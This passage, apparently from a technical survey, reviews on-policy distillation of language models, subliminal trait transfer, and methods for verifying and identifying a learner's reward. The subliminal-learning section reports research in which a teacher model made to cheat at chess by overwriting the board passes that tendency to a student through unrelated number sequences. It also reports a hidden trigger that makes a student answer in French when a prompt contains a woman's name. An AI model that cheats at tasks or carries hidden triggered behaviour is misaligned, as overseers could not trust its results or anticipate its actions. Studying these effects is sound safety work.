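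| | "factor" | "complete" | "guess" | Forward KL, bits | Reverse KL, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Student A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 1.30 |
| Student B | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.79 | 0.84 |

The forward divergence favours student A because student B almost never writes "complete", which the teacher writes about half the time. That alone adds 0.49 × log₂(0.49/0.02) = 2.26 bits to student B's divergence. The reverse divergence favours student B, which relies on one sound method, because student A writes "guess" twenty times as often as the teacher. That adds 0.40 × log₂(0.40/0.02) = 1.73 bits to student A's divergence.

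A student trained on the forward divergence therefore tends to spread its probability over everything the teacher might write, and over some outputs in between that the teacher is unlikely to write. The drone that learned the average of two swerves and flew into a tree made the same kind of error. A student trained on the reverse divergence tends to concentrate on one kind of answer the teacher gives, so its answers vary less. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depended on the task. Reverse divergence did much better when they trained a model to follow many kinds of instructions, while forward divergence did well on arithmetic. Both divergences are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice matters most when realizability fails.

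### What it achieves and what it costs

Realizability also affects whether the queries are worth making. Foster and colleagues showed that a learner with one rule for all steps can do as well from recordings as from queries, but only if it can represent the expert's policy. The students of Agarwal and colleagues could hardly represent their teacher's policy, since the teacher was a version of the language model T5 with about 3 billion parameters and the students had 77 million, 250 million and 800 million.

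All the students started from a version already trained on the task, because a teacher's scores help little when an answer makes no sense. On-policy distillation then improved them 2.1 times as much as the older methods did in summarising news, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in school arithmetic. In summarisation, the smallest student did better after on-policy distillation on 10,000 articles without human-written summaries than after supervised distillation on the full set of about 200,000 articles with summaries. In arithmetic, students that trained only on their own answers beat those that also trained on a fixed dataset.

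*On-Policy Distillation*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in October 2025, uses an even simpler query. The teacher gives only its probability for the token that the student chose. The token's score is log p_T − log p_S, and training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. When student A writes "guess", the score is ln(0.02/0.40) = −3.0. The average score over the student's choices is the negative of the reverse divergence. Giving each token some credit for the scores of later ones didn't improve results in the lab's tests.

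They compare the method to a chess coach who grades every move from blunder to brilliant. Ordinary reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach, since the only feedback is the result of the game.

Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the developers of Qwen3, a Chinese family of open models, in which on-policy distillation took much less computation than reinforcement learning. After training on a teacher's answers, a model with 8 billion parameters solved 55.0% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours.

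In the lab's own experiment, a student of the same size began at 60% after training on 400,000 answers from another model. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. The researchers estimate that training on teacher answers alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. They estimate that this would have taken 9 times as much computation if the answers already existed, and about 30 times as much if the teacher had to write them. These ratios depend on extending a trend line from 400,000 prompts to 2 million.

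Another experiment shows how much of the information comes from the states the student visits. The student trained on a single problem, a limit from calculus, but wrote 5,120 different answers to it over 20 updates. It came close to the teacher's score on the competition. Its attempts followed thousands of paths through the problem, whereas a fixed dataset with one problem and one solution would have contained only one.

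The teacher can be an earlier version of the student instead of a stronger model. The researchers trained a Qwen3 model on their company's documents, which raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its score on following instructions from 85% to 79%. They then trained this model with the original as its teacher, on prompts unrelated to the company, which raised the scores to 41% and 83%.

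*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes how the practice has spread since then. In self-distillation, the student learns from the probabilities of a copy of itself that has seen a worked solution or feedback on a failed attempt. Other methods combine several specialist teachers, or add reinforcement learning on final results. For models that use tools, the state also has to include what the tools return and whatever earlier work the model can still see. The survey reduces these variants to choices about which states to query, what the teacher knows in those states, and how to measure disagreement between teacher and student.

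The strongest teacher isn't always the best choice. In experiments on fixed texts, improving the teacher helped students up to a point and then made them worse, unless they also received more training. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* gives two conditions for success: teacher and student must reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must have abilities that the student hasn't already encountered in training.

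### What the scores mean after a mistake

DAgger relies on an expert whose answers show how to recover from a mistake. A language model's probabilities instead estimate which token is likely to come next. If the text contains a mistake, the likely next token may build on it.

In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a small model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The right answer is zero, because the ice melts. The teacher, a 235-billion-parameter model that solves the problem on its own, gave low scores to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the reasoning before it.

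In this case, the penalties fell where the reasoning went wrong, but they help only if the student can act on them and mistakes don't dominate training. *Correcting or Continuing?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when mistakes do dominate. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters first attempted 800 competition problems and solved 89.6% of them. It solved 684 every time, leaving room for improvement on only 116. Showing the model a worked solution raised its accuracy on those by 26.9 percentage points, so it could use better guidance.

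The researchers then collected 1,034 problems on which the student succeeded at most three times in four, and trained it on 904 of them with a teacher of 4 billion parameters. They varied the direction of the divergence, the software, and whether training could change all of the student's weights or only a small added component that adjusted its internal signals. The divergence from the teacher fell throughout training, but accuracy on problems outside the training set also fell in all eight configurations that the researchers counted. If accuracy had been equally likely to rise or fall in each configuration, the probability of all eight moving in the same direction would be 0.0078.

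That figure makes the result look firmer than it is, because the configurations overlap in their models and test problems. The main test had only 30 problems. Three runs of one configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points, and the untrained student's own score varied between 40.0% and 46.7% from one test to the next. The researchers claim only that the direction of the effect is consistent. In a control, the same software trained a smaller and weaker student on easier problems and raised its accuracy from 43.6% to 48.2% over 1,319 test problems, so the software worked. But the control also used a different teacher, and the change in student, teacher or problem difficulty could each explain why its result was different.

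Yang and colleagues found that a student's agreement with the teacher on the student's own states can rise while the student gets no better at the task. They think this happened because the teacher was continuing the student's errors, but their evidence is indirect. They also trained the student on correct reference solutions, which contain no such errors, and accuracy fell by 11.7 points, though this was a single run. These errors are therefore probably not the whole explanation.

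Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, tested the teacher directly by having it finish a student's partial answers. They used eight sets of mathematics problems and cut off the student's answers after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their length. They then trained the teacher further in two ways, either with ordinary reinforcement learning, where it solved problems from the beginning, or with a version where it practised finishing the student's partial answers. The table gives each teacher's accuracy and the accuracy of a student that learned from it by on-policy distillation. The student scored 22.51% before distillation.

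| Teacher | Solving alone | Finishing the student's answers | Student after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.80% | 53.66% | 39.96% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 61.60% | 54.15% | 39.37% |
| After practice on the student's answers | 60.20% | 56.70% | 41.26% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the teacher better at solving problems but hardly better at continuing from the student's states, and it did not help the student learn more. Practicing on the student's answers produced the best teacher, although that teacher was slightly worse at solving problems alone. Ma and colleagues gained more by also letting the teacher take over briefly where it would reconsider and the student would not, much as human drivers took over to make DAgger safer. This raised the student's accuracy from 41.26% to 47.65%.

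### Confidence is a poor guide

In *Teacher Should Think Ahead*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a teacher's uncertainty falls steadily as it continues a text in its own words, but shows no similar fall when the student continues the text. A learner might use this uncertainty to decide when to ignore the teacher, but the teacher can also be confident in a wrong answer.

*Verify Before You Distill* (AllSpark Team, 2026) tested this by collecting ten teacher answers to each of 2,400 mathematics prompts and 2,400 programming prompts. The teacher's confidence separated the prompts it usually got right from the others only moderately well in mathematics, and no better than chance in programming. Among prompts that the teacher got wrong more than half the time, its most confident answer was wrong 61% of the time in mathematics and 84% in programming. These rates are high partly because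 of how the prompts were selected, since a random answer to them would also be wrong more than half the time. But if confidence were a good guide, the most confident answers should have been wrong much less often.

To fix this, the researchers have the teacher attempt each problem three times and use its scores only if at least two attempts are right. On the other problems, the student learns by reinforcement from whether its own answers are correct. This method beat plain on-policy distillation in all six comparisons, which covered mathematics, programming and instruction-following with two sizes of student. But it requires a program that can check answers, and that program gives the student a reward signal, which an apprentice does not have.

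### When good scores teach nothing

Students can also fail to learn from a teacher that is right. In *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed the version of the method that scores only the tokens the student writes. They show that one update changes the probability p of the written token by an amount proportional, to within a factor of 2, to the score times p·(1−p)², so the change is tiny if p is close to 0.

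Student B above has this problem. It should write "complete" far more often, and the score for doing so is high, at ln(0.49/0.02) = 3.2. But it writes the word only one time in fifty, so it rarely receives that score, and when it does, the change is only about a fifth as large as the one student A gets for writing "guess". Student A unlearns "guess" about a hundred times faster than student B learns "complete".

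Updates at different positions in an answer also interfere with each other, because they change the same network. Updating the student on one position at a time nearly always moved the token's probability in the direction of its score, but updating it on all positions together did so only about half the time.

A single mismatched token can disrupt training on many others. In one pairing, the student and the teacher used different markers to end a text, and the teacher gave the student's marker a probability about six billion times lower than the student did. This position accounted for 32% of the influence that 200 positions had on one another. Training suppressed the student's marker without teaching it to use the teacher's, so the student's answers became longer and repetitive. Its agreement with the teacher remained high, perhaps because repetitive text is easy for both models to predict.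 Zhang and colleagues call this "spurious agreement".

One solution is to use the forward divergence in states where the student gives little probability to the tokens that the teacher favours, because this divergence penalises such omissions. This raised average accuracy on mathematics problems by 1.4 to 2.5 points. Training the student on some of the teacher's answers before the scoring begins also helps, because the student then gives the teacher's tokens some probability.

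### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A student can also learn something that nobody meant to teach it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They remove any data that mentions the trait and train a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes expresses enthusiasm for cats.

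Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when the teacher was a version of GPT-4.1 and the student a Qwen model. In their theoretical explanation, a teacher with a new trait is the base model plus a small change to its weights. When a student starts from the same weights and learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs, on any subject, its weights move in a direction aligned with that change, so it also picks up some of the rest of the change.

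Two studies from 2026 explain the effect more narrowly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found that the student mostly learns a single direction in the network's internal signals, which pushes its behaviour towards the trait. Both it and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* tie the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving the model's weights fixed and learning a small addition to them.

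*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that subliminal learning requires neither LoRA nor a shared starting point, although a shared starting point helps a great deal. The experiments mainly used Pythia, a family of small open models, and measured how likely a student was to name the teacher's favourite animal. Control students were trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how many students were more likely to name the animal than every control, and by how much those students typically exceeded their matched control.

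| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical increase among them, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these rates are well above chance. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary language, so transfer may be weaker in practice.

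In some models, much of the signal lies in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random in the same proportions, independently of the prompt and of each other. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. Students from OLMo, another family of open models, acquired 5% to 36%.

They also tested on-policy distillation, in which the teacher writes no text. The student continued excerpts from ordinary documents, and the researchers removed texts that mentioned the animal, in this case a bear. The student still acquired the teacher's preference in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. Although the remaining texts did not mention bears, words related to bears appeared among the teacher's ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as they did among the original model's.

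Leaving 43 animal names out of the loss sharply reduced the transfer. Some remained when the teacher and student were the same model, but almost none did when a small Pythia model taught a larger one. Part of the trait hidden in the text was therefore visible in the teacher's probabilities.

### From favourite animals to cheating at chess

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) asked in *Beyond Owls* whether more complicated traits can pass in the same way. In each experiment, the teacher and student shared a base model, and the training data had no visible connection to the trait.

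One teacher learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student trained on number sequences and the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. The student then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on no others, so testing it only on prompts without women's names would have missed the behavior.

Another teacher played chess against an engine so strong that the teacher could win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. The researchers adjusted the teacher's internal signals until it tried to cheat in every game. A student trained only on this teacher's number sequences and probabilities tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from teachers with no adjustment or a random one tried to cheat in at most 7.3%.

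In a third experiment, what the student learned depended on the form of the teacher's answers. The trait was a skill, predicting the outputs of a small random network. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text accounted for 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. A student trained only on the tokens that the teacher chose learned the format of the answers but nothing about their values. Training on the teacher's full probabilities makes distillation efficient, but it can also transmit more unintended traits. Transfer sometimes happens without the full probabilities, and the student stayed below the teacher in every experiment.

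These results limit what one can infer when a student's outputs match its teacher's. A student may match its teacher on every number sequence and still share only part of a trait that shows up elsewhere. It may also have acquired a trait that its training data gives no reason to suspect. Testing the teacher isn't enough to tell what a student will inherit, either. Tang and colleagues used invented documents to teach several teachers the preference for bears, varying where the statements about bears appeared in each document. Teachers that read the statements at the beginning scored about as high on the preference test as those that read them at the end, but passed on much less of the preference.

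Even when transfer succeeds, it is unclear what the student has acquired. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier studies of preferences used teachers that liked the animal being tested. A student that names owls more often may have come to prefer owls, or owls may come to mind more easily. Tang and colleagues found that their students named the animal mainly in answer to questions about preferences and much less in other contexts, but either explanation would fit that result. Using a teacher that disliked owls would distinguish the two explanations, because a student that had acquired the teacher's preference would name owls less often, while one that had acquired only the concept might name them more.

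## Testing whether a learner shares the expert's values

In *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021), the human questions the robot instead of the other way round. The robot has finished learning, and the human wants to find out whether its behaviour is good by the human's own reward function. The paper compares this to a driving test, which should be short and work for any candidate.

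A good score on one road is weak evidence that a learner shares the expert's values. Abbeel and Ng's learner matched a driver's performance using reward weights that were higher for driving on the grass than for driving in the next lane.

### A limit on the loss in every state

Let R be the human's reward function, V* the value of the best policy under R, and V^π the value of the robot's policy, also measured by R. The robot is ε-value aligned if

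V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s,

and exactly aligned if this holds with ε = 0. Brown and colleagues look for the smallest set of questions that keeps two error rates below chosen limits. These are the chance that a misaligned robot passes and the chance that an aligned robot fails.

The benchmark is the best possible policy, so a robot that copied a mediocre human perfectly could fail. The definition also covers every state, whereas DIBS and behaviour cloning average over the states the expert visits.

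Suppose a grid has two rows of three cells. The top left cell is the goal, the top middle cell is grey and the other four are white. The human's reward is −1 for entering a white cell, −10 for entering the grey cell and 0 for reaching the goal, which ends the task. Rewards are not discounted. From the top right corner, the short route through the grey cell has a total reward of −10, while the longer route along the bottom row has a total of −3.

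A robot whose own reward is −1 for white and −2 for grey takes the short route from the top right corner and loses 7. From the bottom row, it does what the human would do. If the human always starts in the bottom right corner, the human never visits the top right one. The average loss over the human's states and the KL divergence are then both zero, but the robot is ε-value aligned only if ε is at least 7.

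The definition can be too strict, since a robot can fail to meet it over a single state that the robot would never enter. But states where no policy could do better, such as a bicycle falling past recovery, don't count against the robot.

### The reward functions that fit a policy

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. A policy is optimal if, in every state, taking a different action once and then returning to the policy would earn no more reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each of these comparisons is a linear inequality in the weights. Brown and colleagues call the set of weights that satisfy all the inequalities the policy's consistent reward set. They illustrate it with a small grid of white and grey cells, with one reward weight for each colour.

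In the six-cell grid, let w be the weight of white cells and g the weight of grey ones. The human's policy is optimal if

w ≤ 0 and g ≤ 3w.

The first inequality means that extra steps on white cells gain nothing. The second means that entering three white cells is no worse than entering the grey one.

The all-zero reward satisfies both. It makes every policy optimal, so it belongs to the consistent reward set of every policy in every environment.

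We therefore can't predict much about what a robot will do from its membership of this set. With w = 0 and g = −1, the human's policy is optimal, but so is wandering over white cells forever. With w = −1 and g = −3, both routes from the top right corner have the same total reward, so the robot might cross the grey cell.

Brown and colleagues define a narrower set, the aligned reward set, which contains a reward function only if every policy that is optimal under it is also optimal under the human's. In the six-cell grid, this requires strict inequalities, w < 0 and g < 3w, which exclude all three of these cases. The human's weights are −1 and −10, but weights of −1 and −4 also pass because the robot would make the same choices everywhere in this grid.

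### Four ways to question a rational robot

The main theorem concerns exact alignment and has two conditions. The robot must be rational, meaning that it always chooses an action that is optimal under some reward function. Its reward and the human's must also be weighted sums of the same k features. Brown and colleagues show that an efficient test then exists for each of four kinds of question:

| What the robot reveals | Questions needed | In the six-cell grid |
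|---|---|---|
| Its reward weights | 1 | 1 |
| Its reward in a chosen state | at most k | 2 |
| Its optimal values V and Q | at most k(d + 1), where d is the largest number of states an action can lead to | 4 |
| Which of two trajectories it prefers | grows with the logarithm of the precision required | 2 |

The first three reduce to the same check: the tester works out the robot's weights from its answers and sees whether they satisfy the strict inequalities. Most of these inequalities are usually redundant. In the six-cell grid, all the others follow from the two above, and Brown and colleagues use linear programming to remove redundant ones in larger problems.

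A tester who can query the robot's preferences can ask about the inequalities directly. In the six-cell grid, the tester asks whether the robot would rather go straight to the goal than enter an extra white cell first, and whether it would rather enter three white cells than one grey one.

The proof has a gap if the human has several equally good actions in some state. It compares actions as if the robot would later choose among those equally good actions the way the human does. Suppose the left door is worth 1 to the human, and the right door leads to two rooms that are both worth 0. The robot agrees about the left door and one room, but values the other room at 1.5. If the human picks a room by coin toss, the test values the right door at 0.75 for the robot, which is less than 1, so the robot passes. But the robot would take the right door and go to the room it values at 1.5, leaving the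 human with 0 instead of 1.

The result holds if the human has only one best action in every state. Otherwise, a tester who knows the robot's weights can still compute the robot's optimal policies and evaluate them under the human's reward, a slower method that Brown and colleagues mention. The tester would have to repeat this for each robot.

### Asking only for actions

Many robots cannot report weights or values. If the tester can only name a state and see what the robot does there, Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of questions can establish exact alignment, even when there are few states and actions. A robot that takes a bad action 1% of the time in some state has a 37% chance of giving 100 good answers in a row there. However many questions the tester asks, a robot with a small enough error rate will probably pass. Assuming that the robot is rational doesn't help, because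 any policy is rational under an all-zero reward. If the tester could see the robot's action probabilities, one question per state would be enough.

An approximate test could still be useful, but finding the best set of states to ask about is too slow. It would mean computing policies for many reward functions, checking which are misaligned and then searching through combinations of states. Brown and colleagues tried three shortcuts:

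- *Critical states* are those where the human's best action is worth much more than the average action.
- SCOT, a method for teaching a reward function with as few demonstrations as possible, picks the demonstrations. The tester hides the actions in them and asks the robot to supply them.
- The polytope heuristic asks about the states that produce the non-redundant inequalities. In the six-cell grid, these are the bottom left and top right corners.

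In one grid world, the reward was 50 for reaching a goal, −1 for each step on land and −50 for each step into water. Two questions about trajectories were enough to verify any rational robot. The polytope heuristic tested the robot's actions in two states, while SCOT tested them along a whole path that began near the water and included several redundant states. The critical states test had many more redundant questions.

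The researchers then built grids of various sizes with random rewards and tested 50 misaligned robots. Questions about weights or preferences caught all of them, and SCOT caught nearly all. The polytope heuristic needed fewer questions than SCOT but passed more misaligned robots. The number of critical states grew with the size of the grid, even when the reward function was no more complicated. These accuracy figures count only misaligned robots that passed, so they don't show how often a test would fail an aligned one, though Brown and colleagues designed all three shortcuts never to do so.

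### When the human cannot write the reward down

People who cannot state their reward function can usually say which of two outcomes they prefer. Brown and colleagues used a program that shows a person pairs of short drives in a simulator, asks which one they prefer, and estimates a reward function from the answers. They then asked the robot some of the same questions. To test for ε-alignment, they dropped every pair whose estimated values differed by less than ε, since an ε-aligned robot might disagree with the person about those.

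The researchers first simulated a human with a hidden reward function, who answered 10, 25, 50 or 100 questions. They generated robots so that about half were aligned. The best tests classified every robot correctly, and accuracy improved little beyond 50 answers. One test that made no errors used only six of the 100 questions. However, the researchers counted a robot as aligned if it agreed with the hidden reward on a set of more than 1,000 such questions. The experiment therefore shows that a few preferences can predict many others, but it doesn't measure how well the robots would drive.

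A pilot study with real preferences, which the researchers supplied themselves, reached an accuracy of at most 72%. They labelled a robot as aligned if its best drive looked reasonable. They call this labelling unjustified because it ignores states that a reasonable driver rarely reaches, even though the definition of alignment includes them. Some of the errors may therefore come from incorrect labels.

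Adding questions can also make a test worse. When the researchers generated extra pairs at random and used the estimated reward to answer them, almost no robot passed. Many of these pairs compared two bad drives, and a robot that would never choose either one does not need to rank them as the human does.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) scores a learned reward function by how similarly it and the true one rank a set of trajectories. This avoids training a policy on the learned reward, which takes a lot of compute in long tasks, and the score covers more than the highest-ranked trajectories. The random pairs in the driving study suggest that this standard may be too strict for a robot that only has to act well. But the ranking of bad trajectories may matter if someone will reuse the reward function elsewhere.

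### Choosing where the expert acts

To predict what a learner will do in a new environment, a tester needs to know more about the learner's reward function. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish ambiguity about the reward function that no observation can remove from ambiguity caused by observing an agent in too few environments.

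Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because adding a constant to all the rewards or multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change which choices are best. Amin and Singh regard such differences as superficial. Their guarantee covers only agents that prefer some states to others, because an all-zero reward makes every choice equally good.

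Observing the expert in other environments can remove the rest of the ambiguity about its rewards. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. This could mean that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, is too and the agent passes through it when it lies on a shortest path to x. The agent's behavior in a maze with different walls shows that y is rewarding. In another maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If its discount factor is 0.8, the reward at y must be at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of the reward at x.

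If the experimenter can build any environment, the search takes two stages:

1. Find the best and worst states by a knockout tournament. In each environment, pair up the remaining candidates and let the agent either stay where it is or move to the partner state. Each environment halves the number of candidates.
2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying forever and a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and otherwise to the worst. Adjust the probabilities from one environment to the next until the agent is nearly indifferent.

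If the agent is indifferent between staying in a state and a 60% chance of the best state, that state's reward is 0.6 on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. The searches for these indifference points run in all states at once, so the number of environments needed grows logarithmically with the number of states and the precision required. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough. These queries are demanding because the agent has to reveal its whole policy in each environment.

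Few experimenters can rearrange the world this freely, so Amin and Singh also studied one who could only move the walls of a 10 by 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. When they observed the agent in a single maze, the estimate of some square's reward was off by more than 5 on average, even with the best of many combinations of maze and settings. When several mazes can be used, they propose choosing each one to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible in the worst case. They prove that this needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

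### Two environments for a yes-or-no answer

Brown and colleagues adapt the gambles to check a robot's reward function against a known one. They prove that if two reward functions, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, differ by at most ε(1−γ)/2 in every state, then a robot that is optimal under one is ε-value aligned under the other. This holds for any actions and transitions, so the test only has to show that the rewards are this close.

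Suppose the human's reward for a café is 0.6, γ is 0.9 and ε is 1, a tenth of the highest possible value. The tolerance is then 0.05. In one environment, the robot can stay in the café forever or take a 55% chance of the best state. A robot that shares the human's reward stays. In the other, the chance is 65%, and the same robot gambles. A robot that chooses this way in both environments must have a reward for the café between 0.55 and 0.65. Each environment contains such a choice for every state between the best and the worst, so the robot's two policies are enough to check its rewards for all of those states.

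Two environments are enough because the tester already knows the right answer. The guarantee has two limits not stated in the theorem. A robot whose reward is zero everywhere could pass, since it has no reason to avoid the correct answers. The tester also has to set the tolerance for the longest horizon that matters, because the possible loss from a given reward error grows with γ. With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.05 allows a loss of up to 10.

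### What unlimited data leaves open

Amin and Singh's agent always acts optimally. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) also covers experts who make mistakes, and examines what would stay ambiguous about the reward in a single environment with unlimited data.

In one model, the expert makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The probability of each action is proportional to e^(βA), where A is how much the action is worth compared with the best one, and β sets how reliable the expert is. If β is 1 and the expert chooses one action 88% of the time and another 12%, the first is worth about 2 more. An expert who always chose the better action would reveal only which one it was. A learner that can ask for action probabilities can therefore learn more about the reward from an imperfect expert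 than from a perfect one, provided it knows how the mistakes arise.

| Unlimited data from one environment | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change of reward that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Action probabilities of the error-prone expert | Shaping, and shifts of reward between possible outcomes |
| Error-prone comparisons between pieces of trajectories | Only the rewards of impossible events |
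| Error-free comparisons between pieces of trajectories | At least the scale, and more in some environments |

Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. The Φ terms for intermediate states cancel in the discounted total, so the total from a given starting state changes by the same amount whatever the agent does. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study the resulting ambiguity about the expert's reward when experts receive a bonus for acting randomly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) notes that the ambiguity remains however rich the data is.

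Asking the expert about more states is therefore of limited use. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that earlier work on such queries mainly aimed to resolve uncertainty about the expert's policy in those states. Its method instead chooses new environments for the expert to act in, as Amin and Singh's does.

Ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same decision. Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of data are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment that produced them, but they may not be enough in a new environment. Suppose an action leads to a garden or a street with equal probability, and the true reward is 1 for either. A false reward function that gives 101 for the garden and −99 for the street has the same average, so no behaviour in this environment can distinguish the two functions. If the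 action leads to the garden 90% of the time in a new environment, its expected reward is 81 under the false function and still 1 under the true one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward can be arbitrarily wrong for every action whose transitions have changed. Their theorem assumes that rewards can depend on the outcome of an action. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, this error cannot occur, although shaping still can. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) studies how to use the learned reward robustly, given that some ambiguity will remain.

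### An expert with a simpler picture of the world

All these methods assume that the expert and the observer understand the environment in the same way. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee and would much prefer a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she could reach through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she prefers fast food.

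Alice is using a state abstraction that groups locked and unlocked buildings together. Rane and colleagues build on a theory by Mark Ho, David Abel and others, in which people save mental effort by planning with simplified versions of a problem, called construals. DIBS would reproduce Alice's walk to the restaurant, which is enough for a learner that only has to copy her. To infer her reward function, a learner also has to work out which distinctions she was making.

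Standard inverse reinforcement learning asks which reward function would make the observed path likely in the real environment. Rane and colleagues ask which combination of reward function and construal would make it likely. They use a bound from a 2021 paper by Viano and colleagues to limit how much value a learner can lose by ignoring the construal. The limit is

γ · Rmax/(1−γ)² · D,

where Rmax is the largest reward in size and D is the largest difference between the real transition probabilities and those the expert has in mind, summed over next states. With γ = 0.9, Rmax = 1 and D = 0.02, the loss is at most 1.8 out of a possible 10. The limit grows with the square of the horizon, as the repaired bound for DIBS does.

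The test used three grids with a pink goal, a yellow goal and blue blocks. Some blocks had lighter blue notches that a walker could pass through. A simulated walker that preferred pink but ignored the notches reached the pink goal only in the grid where it didn't need a notch, and went to the yellow goal in the other two. The standard method confidently inferred that this walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink.

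The grid with the open path made it possible to tell a preference for yellow from ignorance of the notches. In the other two grids, both explain the behaviour equally well. When the observer also considers construals, behaviour in a single environment becomes more ambiguous, and the observer again needs a second environment to resolve the ambiguity.

The researchers showed the same paths to 100 people. The table gives the share who correctly identified the walker's preferred goal.

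| Walker | Preferred pink | Preferred yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Understood the notches | 99% | 98% |
| Ignored the notches | 70% | 98% |

Most people got the hard case right. Across the four cases, people's judgments correlated at 0.970 with the joint method and 0.757 with the standard one. Four cases are very few for a correlation, and the second figure could easily be due to chance. The instructions told participants that walkers might overlook the notches and would always choose their favourite goal if they thought they could reach it. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this information, but not whether they would think of it themselves.

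Rane and colleagues acknowledge that their two construals were fixed in advance, while real situations have many features that a person might miss. In a later paper, *Concept Alignment* (2024), they argue more broadly that people and AI systems need shared concepts before anyone can align their values.

This is a problem for the driving test too, because its main theorem assumes that human and robot share features. Brown and colleagues reply that newer methods let a robot detect when its features can't explain a person's input and ask for what is missing. They add that an approximate match may be enough. But neither reply addresses a mistake by the human. If Alice wrote the test without knowing about the unlocked door, a robot that fetched her coffee from the bakery would fail it.

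### Auditing a language model's reward

A tester cannot read reward weights directly off a language model. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) try to estimate them from the text the model writes. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters to produce less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. They then took pairs of short continuations of the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from the original, and looked for reward weights that would score the trained model's continuation higher.

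The output is a probability distribution over weights, so the auditor can see how much is still uncertain. The average estimated rewards for toxic and harmless text differed by 1.3 standard deviations for a 1-billion-parameter model and 1.8 for an 8-billion-parameter one. The estimate became more uncertain for texts unlike its data. On a harder task, judging which of two answers was more helpful, it was right only about 73% of the time.

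The researchers also retrained the original model with the estimated reward instead of the classifier, and toxicity fell by about as much. When they used an estimate from only the first fifth of the data, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing repetitive text that ended abruptly. An estimate can therefore fit the first examples and still be a bad target for training.

In this audit, unlike a real one, the researchers knew the right answer because they had chosen the model's objective. Like Abbeel and Ng's weights, the estimate reflects only differences between the two sides being compared, so it would not reveal a bad objective that both models shared.

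A narrow distribution also doesn't prove that the estimate is right. Bou and colleagues found that updating in five rounds produced a much narrower distribution than a single round, even where accuracy was similar. In exact Bayesian inference, the same data gives the same result in one batch or five, so some of the narrowing may come from their approximation. They acknowledge that their reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, which may be too simple for complex behaviour.

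### A learner that recognises the test

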